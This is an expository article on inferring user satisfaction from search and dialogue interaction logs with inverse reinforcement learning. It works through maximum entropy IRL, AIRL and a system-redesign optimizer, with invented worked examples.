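# Inferring User Satisfaction from Interaction Logs with Inverse Reinforcement Learning

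## Interaction logs, hidden satisfaction and the user as a decision-maker

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring a goal from behaviour. A researcher observes an agent, assumes that it acts to gain some reward, and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. Since about 2010, researchers have applied these methods to people who use dialogue systems, search engines and other interactive software. Such systems log their users' actions in detail but usually do not record how satisfied the users are. If the inference works, designers can use the reward function in place of the missing ratings to compare versions of a system.

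The data come from an interaction log, a record of what the system showed and what the user did. One short search session might look like this in a log (the session is invented, but the pattern is common):

| Time | What the system showed | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Start page | Searched for "pharmacy opening hours" |
| 10:02:07 | Results page | Clicked the second result |
| 10:02:15 | Home page of a pharmacy chain | Went back and searched for "pharmacy station road sunday" |
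| 10:02:31 | New results page | Left |

The last line of the log is the same whether the user read the Sunday hours right under the first link and put the phone away, or found nothing useful on the page, gave up and called the shop.

Search researchers call a query that ends without a click an abandoned query, and for a long time they generally treated abandonment as a sign that the search engine had failed. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page itself met the user's need. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), which deals with search engines that generate answers, human labelers judged 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries successful and the rest unsuccessful. The sample over-represents difficult sessions, so the split in ordinary traffic may well differ. *Leaving So Soon?*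 asked people why they had abandoned a search, and in one case in five the reason had nothing to do with satisfaction. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) mentions interruptions and undirected searching among the reasons.

### Satisfaction, engagement and hand-made objectives

Satisfaction is how good the user judges the experience to be. *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction* (2018) quotes a definition of satisfaction as "the fulfillment of a specified desire or goal". Engagement is measured activity, such as clicks, session length and dwell time (how long the user stays on a page). Interaction logs record engagement but not satisfaction.

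In the 2026 sample, 93.5% of the 5,009 clicked queries were successful, so a click was decent evidence that the search had gone well. But counting only clicked queries as successes would have missed 1,008 successful searches, more than one in six of all the successes in the sample. Dwell time is more ambiguous, since a user who stays on a page for two minutes may be reading the answer or looking for it.

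Finer signals help to some extent. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* uses reading times and touch gestures to tell good abandonment from bad, and other researchers have trained neural networks on mouse movements. These classifiers still need training sessions already labeled with their outcomes. Users could supply the labels, but most leave no rating after they use a digital assistant, as Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*. Frequent requests for feedback also cost money and can spoil the experience the designer is trying to measure, a problem that Ziming Li (2020) raises for dialogue systems in the doctoral thesis *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-driven Objectives*.

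So designers write an objective by hand. For a system that books tickets or takes orders in conversation, Li says they usually set a large positive reward if the dialogue succeeds, a large negative one if it fails, and a small penalty for every turn. A system trained this way can complete nearly every task and still irritate people with redundant steps. PARADISE, an older scheme that Walker and colleagues designed in 1997, represented a dialogue system's performance as a linear function of task completion and of costs such as length. In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) report the objection that this linear form had no theoretical or experimental grounding. They also quote the dialogue researcher Paek, who called the reward function "the most hand-crafted aspect" of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to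 maximize its reward.

Li and colleagues add that hand-made objectives require expert knowledge to write, are expensive to maintain, and don't carry over from one task to the next. For example, an objective based on clicks is useful for a results page but not for a voice assistant. A system that maximises a hand-made objective perfectly may still serve its users badly.

### A session as a series of choices

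To infer a reward from a log, researchers need a model of the session as a series of choices. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. With a search engine as the example, they are:

- $S$, the set of states. A state is a response from the system, such as the start page or a particular results page.
- $A$, the set of actions open to the user: run a query, click a result, reformulate, leave.
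- $T$, the transition distribution. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the system moves to state $s'$ after the user takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $r$, the reward function. Here $r(s)$ stands for the satisfaction that the user gets from state $s$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

The user's way of behaving is a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. One session from the log, written as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory:

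$$\zeta = S_0, A_0, S_1, A_1, S_2, A_2, \ldots$$

A complete record would also include a reward after each action, $R_1, R_2, R_3$ and so on, but the log lacks these.

The value of a starting state is the total discounted reward that a user can expect from there, averaged over all the ways in which the session might go:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots \;\big|\; S_0 = s \,\big]$$

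Here $s$ is the starting state, and the superscript $\pi$ marks the policy that the user follows.

With $\gamma$ set to 0.9, the total reward for the pharmacy session is $R_1 + 0.9R_2 + 0.81R_3$, where the three rewards belong to the first results page, the chain's home page and the second results page. If the user found the hours at the end, $R_3$ might be 1 and the others 0, for a total of 0.81. If the user gave up, all three might be 0. The trajectory is the same in both cases, so the log's ambiguity remains in the model as uncertainty about the size of $R_3$.

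The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the user got there. A user may well react differently to a results page after a failed click than to the same page seen fresh, and if that difference matters, the designer has to include it in the definition of the state. Somebody who knows the system still has to decide what counts as a state, so Li and colleagues seem to go too far when they present their approach as independent of any domain knowledge.

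### The user as agent

Researchers brought reinforcement learning into dialogue systems in the late 1990s, with the system rather than the user as the decision-maker. In this usual arrangement, the system learns what to show or say, and the user is its environment.

| | Usual arrangement | Inferring satisfaction with IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The system | The user |
| Environment | The user | The system |
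| Actions | What to show or say next | Query, click, reformulate, leave |
| Reward | A hand-made score or feedback from users | The user's own satisfaction, which is unknown |

The user replaces the search engine as the agent because the user is the one who gets value from a search. A model that assigns the reward to the search engine has to define that value separately, through a formula or a rating. With the user as the agent, the reward represents the user's own satisfaction, and the user's choices become evidence about it.

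The swap also lets a designer change the environment. A robot has to adapt to the physical world, but here the environment is software, and its owner can rewrite $T$. Li and colleagues therefore define an interactive system as a triple $(S, A, T)$, all of which the designer controls, within practical limits. For example, a person who books a holiday has to enter payment details at some point, however good the design.

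### The inverse problem and how it reached interactive systems

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy in an MDP whose reward function is given. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of what it perceives, and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated the problem mathematically for MDPs and gave the first algorithms for it. They thought it could help a machine learn a skill from an expert's example, or help a scientist find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Inferring satisfaction from a log is closer to the scientist's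 use, because the goal is to find out what the user values rather than to teach a search engine to imitate the user's queries.

Ng and Russell also identified the central difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers need a way to choose among the candidates. They also need a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule linking a user's reward function to the user's actions. The usual rule, called the optimality assumption, is that users choose the actions that maximise their expected total reward, exactly or up to random noise.

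The early applications of inverse reinforcement learning were mostly physical. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flight data, and programs that predicted taxi routes. Research on spoken dialogue extended the method to interactive systems, though studies differed on whose reward to infer.

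In early work, the decision-maker was the operator. Paek and Pieraccini suggested in 2008 that a dialogue system could learn a reward function from conversations between people and use it to imitate human operators. Boularias and colleagues tried a version of this in 2010, in an experiment where a human expert secretly took the machine's place and saw only the noisy text from its speech recogniser. El Asri and colleagues objected that such experiments are expensive, and that for some choices, such as which speaking style to use, no human expert knows the right answer. In their own method, experts scored each recorded dialogue between −1 and 1, and two algorithms spread the scores over the states of the conversation. On a telephone system that booked technicians' visits, the resulting rewards came close to the experts' scores. This method avoids guessing at satisfaction from behaviour, but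 someone must be paid to score the dialogues.

In *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011) instead modelled the user as an agent in an MDP and inferred the reward function behind the user's behaviour. Developers train and test dialogue systems on simulated users because real conversations are costly to collect, and the simulators of the time aimed mainly to reproduce the statistics of an existing set of dialogues. *Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* used the same technique to separate different kinds of user within one set of dialogues, and *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* set out a framework in which user and system adapt to each other over time. Pietquin (2013) brought this work together in *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*. Researchers in this line of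 work still used the inferred reward mainly to produce realistic behaviour, and none treated it as a measure of how well the system served people.

*Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Grotov and colleagues, 2018) proposed inferring the user's reward function from logs without any ratings, then redesigning the system to increase that reward. The идea was tested on simulated users. Two of its assumptions are open to doubt. It assumes that all users have roughly the same reward function, so the log can be treated as one person's, although dialogue researchers had already found it worthwhile to model several kinds of user separately. It also assumes that continued use indicates a certain level of satisfaction. This is plausible for a music service but less so for search, where satisfied users often leave, and it risks measuring engagement again and calling it satisfaction.

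### Why infer a reward and not just copy the behaviour

A simpler project would be to learn the users' policy directly, for example that 70% of users on a page click the first result, 20% reformulate and 10% leave. That may be enough to predict what people will do on the present system. But as Arora and Doshi explain, following Russell, even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies and at most needs extending to the new states. Ng and Russell called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Jordan Alexander's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans*). This transferability is also why Chandramohan's simulated users could change their strategy when the developers changed the dialogue system, whereas a simulator built to reproduce old conversations has no principled way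 to do so.

Suppose the reward function inferred from many sessions like the pharmacy search assigns 1 to a page that shows the hours the user wants and 0 to any other page. On the present design, the user reaches such a page at the third step, for a total of 0.81. A designer considers putting the hours at the top of the first results page. There are no logs of this new design, and the old policy would predict that most users still click a link even when the answer is already on the page. But the reward function allows an immediate estimate. If the new page shows the right hours nine times in ten, and the user otherwise finds them in the same way as before, the expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.981.

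The estimate requires a reward for the new page, but a table of rewards for existing pages has no entry for a page that nobody has seen. Li and colleagues (2018) therefore write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state. With suitable features, such as whether the page displays opening hours, a new page's reward can be calculated from properties that past users have already responded to. If the main attraction of a new design appears in no past session, the log provides no basis for estimating its value.

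## How inverse reinforcement learning turns logs into a reward function

Once the reward is a weighted sum of features, finding a reward function means finding the weights. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values for state $s$, the reward is

$$r(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \theta_2\phi_2(s) + \cdots$$

where $\theta$ is the list of unknown weights. Most methods find them by trial and correction:

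1. Choose trial weights, often all zero.
2. Predict how users with those weights would behave on the present system. This takes a behavioural model and the transition distribution, which the system's owner can read from the software or estimate from the log.
3. Compare the prediction with the log.
4. Change the weights to shrink the difference, then return to step 2.

A person has to choose the features, and a poor choice limits which reward functions can be learned. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that a driver's true reward is perhaps "personal happiness", which is easy to name, but a computer can use it only as a function of the state.

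A small invented example will help to compare the methods. On a help site, every user can open a quick answer, an article, both or neither before leaving. One feature counts quick answers and the other counts articles. The log holds 100 sessions:

| Session | Answer feature | Article feature | Sessions in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Article only | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 20 |
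| Neither | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Seventy users opened the answer and forty opened an article, so the observed feature rates are 0.70 and 0.40. The sessions are short enough to leave out discounting. A session's total reward is therefore $\theta_1$ if the user opens the answer, plus $\theta_2$ if the user opens an article.

### Users who always choose the best action

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the strictest behavioural model, in which the user never makes a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation compactly. Let $r$ be the list of rewards, one per state, and let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$. Number the actions so that the user's choice has the label $a^*$ in every state. If the value of a state includes its own reward, then the list of values $v$ satisfies

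$$v = r + \gamma P_{a^*} v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The user's choice is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. In symbols, $P_{a^*}v$ must be at least as large as $P_a v$ in every state. Substituting for $v$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

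The symbol $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds for each state separately. A system with 64 states and four actions gives 64 × 3 = 192 inequalities, and any reward function that satisfies them all could explain the behaviour.

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any log, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore add two preferences. They favour rewards that make the user's action much better than the next best one, within a limit on the size of the rewards. They also penalise large rewards, which, as Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient, pushes the reward for most states to zero and leaves a few states with nonzero rewards. The problem is then a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly.

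Real logs fit this model badly, because different users do different things on the same page. If every action in the log is optimal under one shared reward function, all the actions users took from a given state must be equally good. On the help site, all four kinds of session appear in the log, so all four must have the same total reward. That requires $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$, so the only solution is the zero function, even though five times as many users opened only the answer as opened nothing.

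One option is to allow a margin of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps every reward function under which each person falls short of the optimum by no more than a set amount. With weights of (1, 0), the best session on the help site is worth 1 and the average session is worth 0.70, so a margin of 0.30 would keep these weights. But someone has to choose the margin, and a wider margin keeps more reward functions.

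### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng had a different goal. They wanted a machine to perform as well as a human expert, and they showed that it could do so without knowing the expert's reward function. Their central quantity is the total of each feature that a policy collects on average, with later states discounted:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2) + \cdots\big]$$

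These totals are called feature expectations, written $\mu(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$. Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights $\theta$ are. Real users of the help site open answers at a rate of 0.70 and articles at a rate of 0.40, so any simulated population with the same rates earns the same average reward as they do, $0.70\,\theta_1 + 0.40\,\theta_2$. If the feature expectations differ by at most $\epsilon$, the rewards also differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided the weights are no larger than an agreed size.

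Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list, and then looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list. It repeats these steps until the margin is below $\epsilon$, at which point some mixture of the listed policies closely matches the expert. The number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

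The algorithm uses the reward weights from each iteration to find the next policy, and Abbeel and Ng say that these weights may not be the expert's true ones. This is a serious problem for a designer who wants to use the weights to measure satisfaction, though it hardly matters for a self-driving car, which only has to drive well.

Another problem is that different mixtures of policies can give the same feature rates. For almost any pair of weights on the help site, one kind of session is best, and an optimal policy would produce it every time. No such policy gives rates of 0.70 and 0.40, so the algorithm has to mix several, as if it drew a policy at random before each session. The share of sessions with both items could be anything from 10% to 40%, with the other shares adjusted to keep the feature rates the same.

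### The maximum entropy solution

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) keep the matching condition and add a rule for choosing among the mixtures. They choose the highest-entropy probability distribution over possible trajectories that still reproduces the observed feature counts. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice favours no trajectory more than the feature counts require.

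Write $f_\zeta$ for the feature counts of a trajectory $\zeta$, that is, the sum of $\phi(s)$ over its states, and $\tilde f$ for the average counts in the log. The problem is to maximise

$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1.$$

The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Let $\theta$ be the multipliers for the feature counts and $\lambda$ the one for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

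$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0,$$

and therefore

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_\zeta \exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta).$$

The multipliers now have the same place in the formula as reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e$ ≈ 2.72 times as likely. The derivation began with feature counts and entropy, not user satisfaction, and the reward interpretation was added afterward. Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive a more general version in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and say they are "(somewhat) justified" in reading the multipliers as reward weights.

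To find $\theta$, choose the weights that make the log as probable as possible. The average log-probability of a recorded session is

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta),$$

and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta.$$

The gradient of $L$ is the observed feature counts minus the predicted ones. If users open more answers than the current weights predict, the weight on opening answers goes up. The weights stop changing when the two sets of counts match. When the user's actions fully determine the next state, $L$ has a single peak, so small uphill steps cannot get stuck on a lower one.

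### The help site, worked through

Start with both weights at zero. Each of the four possible sessions then has a weight of $e^0 = 1$ and a predicted share of 25%. The predicted feature rates are 0.50 and 0.50, against 0.70 and 0.40 in the log, so the first gradient is

$$(0.70 - 0.50,\; 0.40 - 0.50) = (0.2,\; -0.1).$$

A full step in that direction changes the weights to (0.2, −0.1) and the predicted rates to 0.550 and 0.475. The next gradient is (0.150, −0.075), which is smaller but has the same signs. Repeated steps bring the weights to $\theta$ = (0.85, −0.41), where the gradient is zero.

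| Session | Share in the log | $\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)$ | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.50 | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| Article only | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.20 | 1.56 | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The predicted rates are now correct, at 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70 for answers and 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40 for articles, but the predicted sessions are still wrong. The model predicts that 28 users in 100 open both items, when only 20 did, and that 18 open neither, when only 10 did.

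This happens because the two features record how often users opened each item, but not how often they opened both. Without that information, the highest-entropy solution treats the two choices as independent, which makes the probability of opening both 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. In the log, the choices are far from independent. Of the 70 users who opened the answer, 20 also opened an article (29%), compared with 20 of the 30 who didn't open the answer (67%). *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) calls the maximum entropy choice "the least biased explanation of the data". That description is fair as long as "the data" means the feature counts, because the method uses nothing else in the log.

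### What the negative weight means

Articles have a weight of −0.41, although 40% of users opened one. The negative weight does not necessarily mean that articles displeased people.

If the weight were zero, users would open an article half the time, because two of the four possible sessions include one. The log shows 40%, so the weight is negative. The weight compares opening an article with not opening one and reflects everything that affects that choice, including reading time, so the 40 people who opened one may still have been delighted with it.

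The 50% benchmark comes from giving each possible session a base weight of 1, and it would change under other assumptions. Suppose the site showed the article link in only half of the sessions, so that all 40 openings came from 50 users. Then 80% of the users who saw the link opened the article, and the weight becomes $\ln(0.8/0.2)$ = 1.39. An analyst who overlooked what the system had shown would use a rate of 40% and infer a negative weight.

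The weight also depends on how the analyst counts possible sessions. If the site has three articles, a user can open at most one, and each counts as a separate possibility, three of the four possible sessions include an article. The same 40% then gives a weight of −1.50. Ziebart and colleagues defend treating whole trajectories equally with a road example, in which three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. An older model, which divides the probability at each junction, gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. The equal split makes sense for a taxi driver who knows every street, but it's less convincing for a user who hasn't yet seen what is behind a link.

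The choice of features can also reverse the sign of a weight. If we add a third feature that equals 1 when a session includes both items, the weights become 1.61 for an answer, 0.69 for an article and −1.61 for the combination, and all four predicted shares match the log exactly. An article now has a positive weight on its own, but after a quick answer its net weight is 0.69 − 1.61 = −0.92. This is a much more sensible account of the log, because it implies that users want an article when they haven't had a quick answer and mostly don't bother when they have. A designer who relied on the two-feature version might remove the articles, and most of the users who skip the quick answer would lose what they came for.

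With only 100 sessions, the 95% margin of error puts the article rate anywhere from about 30% to 50%, and so the two-feature weight anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.

### Longer sessions and chance

The help site has four possible sessions, so adding up $Z(\theta)$ is easy. But a 30-step session with four actions at each step has more than $10^{18}$ possible action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues use a two-pass calculation to avoid listing them. The first pass works backwards from the end of the session and gives the probability of each action in each state. The second works forwards from the start and gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying those visits by the features gives the predicted counts for the gradient.

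A user who types a query doesn't fully control which results come back. For such cases, the 2008 method uses an approximation that multiplies the exponential of each trajectory's reward by the probability of its random events, which biases its predictions toward risky choices. Suppose one link always leads to a page worth 1, while another leads with equal probability to a page worth 2 or a page worth 0. Both links are worth 1 on average, but the approximation compares $e^1$ = 2.72 with $0.5e^2 + 0.5e^0$ = 4.19 and predicts that 61% of users will choose the second link. If users actually split evenly, the fitted value of the better page would be about 1.5 instead of 2.

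Ziebart later corrected this with maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer call the most popular formulation of IRL. It measures only the randomness in the user's own choices, given what the user knows at the time. The solution has a recursive form:

$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big]$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

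Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is a softened maximum over the actions. The expectation averages over chance before the exponential is applied, so the two links in the example get 50% each. The gradient is still observed minus predicted feature counts, discounted if the model uses discounting. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes this behavioural model as a Boltzmann-rational user, who chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. In these formulas $\beta$ is 1.

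Ziebart and colleagues tested the original method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route, including the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others. In 53.0% of these, the method's most likely route overlapped with at least 90% of the real one. The junction-by-junction model reached that overlap in 50.4% of trips, and a model that picked the fastest route did so in 43.1%.

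The method can therefore predict what people do, though only modestly better than its nearest rival. Ziebart and colleagues could also take each trip's destination from where the taxi stopped, so they only had to infer the driver's preferences among roads. A search log lacks this advantage because the last page of a session may not be what the user was looking for, as in the pharmacy example.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

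The method still has two limits. The two passes need a table of states to run over, and no such table exists when the state is a long list of continuous measurements. A weighted sum also cannot represent the value of an article that is useful only when there is no quick answer, unless someone adds that combination as a feature.

A neural network can represent such a reward without the extra feature, as long as the state records whether the user has opened the answer. The gradient formula hardly changes. Gleave and Toyer explain that the derivative of the reward with respect to the network's parameters replaces the features. The entropy argument no longer applies when the reward is non-linear, but they say the method still seems to work well in practice.

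The harder problem is $Z(\theta)$, the sum over all trajectories. One solution is to estimate it from a sample of simulated sessions, dividing each session's exponential by the probability of drawing that session. Li and colleagues explain that such estimates vary wildly when they use whole sessions. Fu and colleagues therefore worked with single steps in the method they proposed in 2017, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains three connected parts:

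| Part | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reward network | The features of a state | A reward |
| Policy | The current state and, during training, a score for each action it takes | A probability for each action |
| Discriminator | Steps from the log and steps from the policy, with the reward-based score and the policy's probability for each | The probability that a step came from the log |

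A step here is a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. The discriminator's output is

$$D = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = r(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward network and $h$ is a second network that estimates how promising each state is. Training alternates between two updates. In one, the policy produces simulated sessions, and the program adjusts $r$ and $h$ so that $D$ gets better at telling these from the log. In the other, the policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $f - \log \pi$ as its reward, so that its sessions become harder to distinguish from real ones.

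Suppose 70% of real users click the first result, the simulated policy does so 20% of the time, and $f$ for that click has reached $\ln 0.7$ = −0.36. Then $D$ = 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78, so the discriminator assigns a 78% probability that the click came from the log. The policy's reward for clicking is −0.36 − ln 0.2 = 1.25, so training increases its click rate. When that rate reaches 70%, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is zero. As before, the score rises for actions that real users take more often than simulated ones.

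This method needs no ratings, because the discriminator's only labels are "from the log" and "from the policy", which the program already has. It does need a working copy or model of the system, because training involves running the policy's actions and recording what happens next.

At the end of training, $f$ equals the logarithm of the users' action probabilities. It therefore measures how attractive an action is compared with the alternatives on the same page, not the reward of a state. The network $h$ is meant to absorb the difference. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) write in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that AIRL often selects a reward that depends only on the state, because such a reward transfers better to other environments. A designer who plans to change the system needs a reward that still applies after the change.

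Li and colleagues applied AIRL to a simulated system whose states were lists of 50 numbers and whose users had ten possible actions. They trained it on 20,000 simulated sessions of up to 40 steps each. They note two limitations of their work, which are that adversarial training becomes intractable for complex real behaviour and that learning a reliable reward function takes many high-quality sessions. The learned reward function is also harder to inspect, because an analyst can question a single weight, such as the −0.41 on articles above, more easily than the parameters of a neural network. Hong and colleagues point out that AIRL also makes assumptions about users similar to those of maximum entropy IRL.

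### Learning from scored sessions

Distance-minimisation inverse reinforcement learning (DM-IRL) works from scored sessions, as El Asri and colleagues did with dialogues, and so needs no behavioural model. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the discounted features of a session are

$$\psi(\zeta) = \phi(S_0) + \gamma\,\phi(S_1) + \gamma^2\phi(S_2) + \cdots,$$

and the method looks for weights that make $\theta \cdot \psi(\zeta)$ as close as possible to the session's score. This is ordinary regression. It doesn't matter whether the user acted well or badly, because the evidence is the score and not the choice.

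Ratings and choices can lead to different weights. Suppose the help site's users rate their sessions, and the average scores are 0.8 for the answer only, 0.5 for an article only, 0.9 for both and 0 for neither. A least-squares fit, again without discounting, gives weights of 0.73 for the answer and 0.33 for an article. Maximum entropy IRL gave articles a weight of −0.41 with the same 100 sessions and the same two features. The two article weights are compatible because people rated sessions that included an article higher, but few chose to open one. The regression weight is closer to satisfaction than the IRL weight.

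Li and colleagues use DM-IRL only as a best case. They calculated each simulated session's score from the true reward function, so the regression recovered that function exactly. Real ratings, where they exist, are incomplete because only people who chose to open an article can rate a session that contains one. The 0.33 may therefore be a poor estimate of how much the other 60 users would have liked it.

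## Using the inferred reward to redesign the system

A designer who has a reward function can compare two versions of a system by hand, as in the example of the pharmacy's opening hours, but a real system has far too many possible versions for this. The Interactive System Optimizer (ISO), which Li and colleagues described in 2020, automates the search for a better version. In each round, an inverse reinforcement learning method infers a reward function from the log, and the optimizer looks for the system responses that would earn users the most reward. The designer releases the new version, users adapt to it, and their sessions become the log for the next round.

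### The objective

The optimizer leaves the pages and the users' actions alone. It changes only the transition distribution $T$, which determines the page that follows each action. Li and colleagues define the quality of a system as the most value that any user policy could obtain from it:

$$V_*(T) = \max_{\pi} V_T^{\pi}$$

Here $V_T^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ when the system responds according to $T$. The best system is the one with the highest quality:

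$$T^* = \arg\max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} V_*(T)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transition distributions that the designer could actually build.

This objective scores a system by what a perfect user could get out of it. Suppose a search engine with elaborate query commands is worth 0.9 to an expert and 0.4 to everyone else, while a simpler one is worth 0.7 to everybody. The elaborate one scores higher under this objective, even if hardly any of its users are experts.

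The general idea of optimising an environment already existed when Li and colleagues called it novel to treat the system as an environment that its owner can reprogram. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) set out a framework for improving a policy and its environment together, with changes made by either the agent or an outside supervisor. *Learn to Change the World* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2025) described agents with two levels of action, one for changing the transition probabilities and one for acting within them. Both works start from a known reward. A designer who uses ISO has to infer the reward from the people whose environment is about to change, so any mistake about what they want is built into the redesigned product.

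### Why the transitions need limits

The set $\mathcal{T}$ has to rule out some next pages for some combinations of page and action. If $T$ were unrestricted, the optimization problem would be trivial, because the best system would jump to the most valuable page after every action. A travel site, for example, could show a confirmed hotel booking before the user had picked a hotel. Li and colleagues point out that a booking system can't show the payment page until it knows the hotel and room type, and it may also have to ask the user to choose between several hotels.

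The limits also have to cover things that only the user can decide. In the earlier *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2017) inferred rewards from the logs of visitors using information points in an archaeological museum. Their model had 72 states, one for each combination of eight topics, three objects per topic and three lengths of stay. They used it only to infer rewards. An optimizer that could freely choose the next state in this model would choose how long each visitor stays, which no museum can do. A model that is good enough for inference may therefore need different states for redesign.

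### One round, line by line

The algorithm treats the system, rather than the user, as the agent. This is possible because $T(s' \mid s,a)$ has the same form as a policy. A policy is a rule for picking an action given a state, and $T$ is a rule for picking the next page given the current page and the user's action. The designer can therefore improve $T$ with any standard reinforcement learning method.

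| | User's MDP | System's MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The user | The system |
| State | The current page, $s$ | The current page and the user's action, $(s,a)$ |
| Action | The user's action, $a$ | The next page, $s'$ |
| Transitions | The system's responses, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ | The user's next action, $\pi(a' \mid s')$ |
| Reward | $r(s)$ | $r(s)$ |

The discount factor is the same in both. The nine lines of the algorithm are:

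1. Take the present system $(S, A, T)$, the inferred reward $r$, the discount factor and the distribution of starting pages.
2. Put them together as the user's MDP.
3. Solve this MDP for the user's best policy, $\pi_*$.
4. Build the system's MDP by swapping the roles as in the table.
5. Draw starting states for the system's MDP, each made up of a starting page and a first action from $\pi_*$.
6. Use the present $T$ as the system's initial policy.
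7. Improve that policy by reinforcement learning.
8. Copy the improved policy back into the user's MDP as the new transition distribution.
9. Output the redesigned system.

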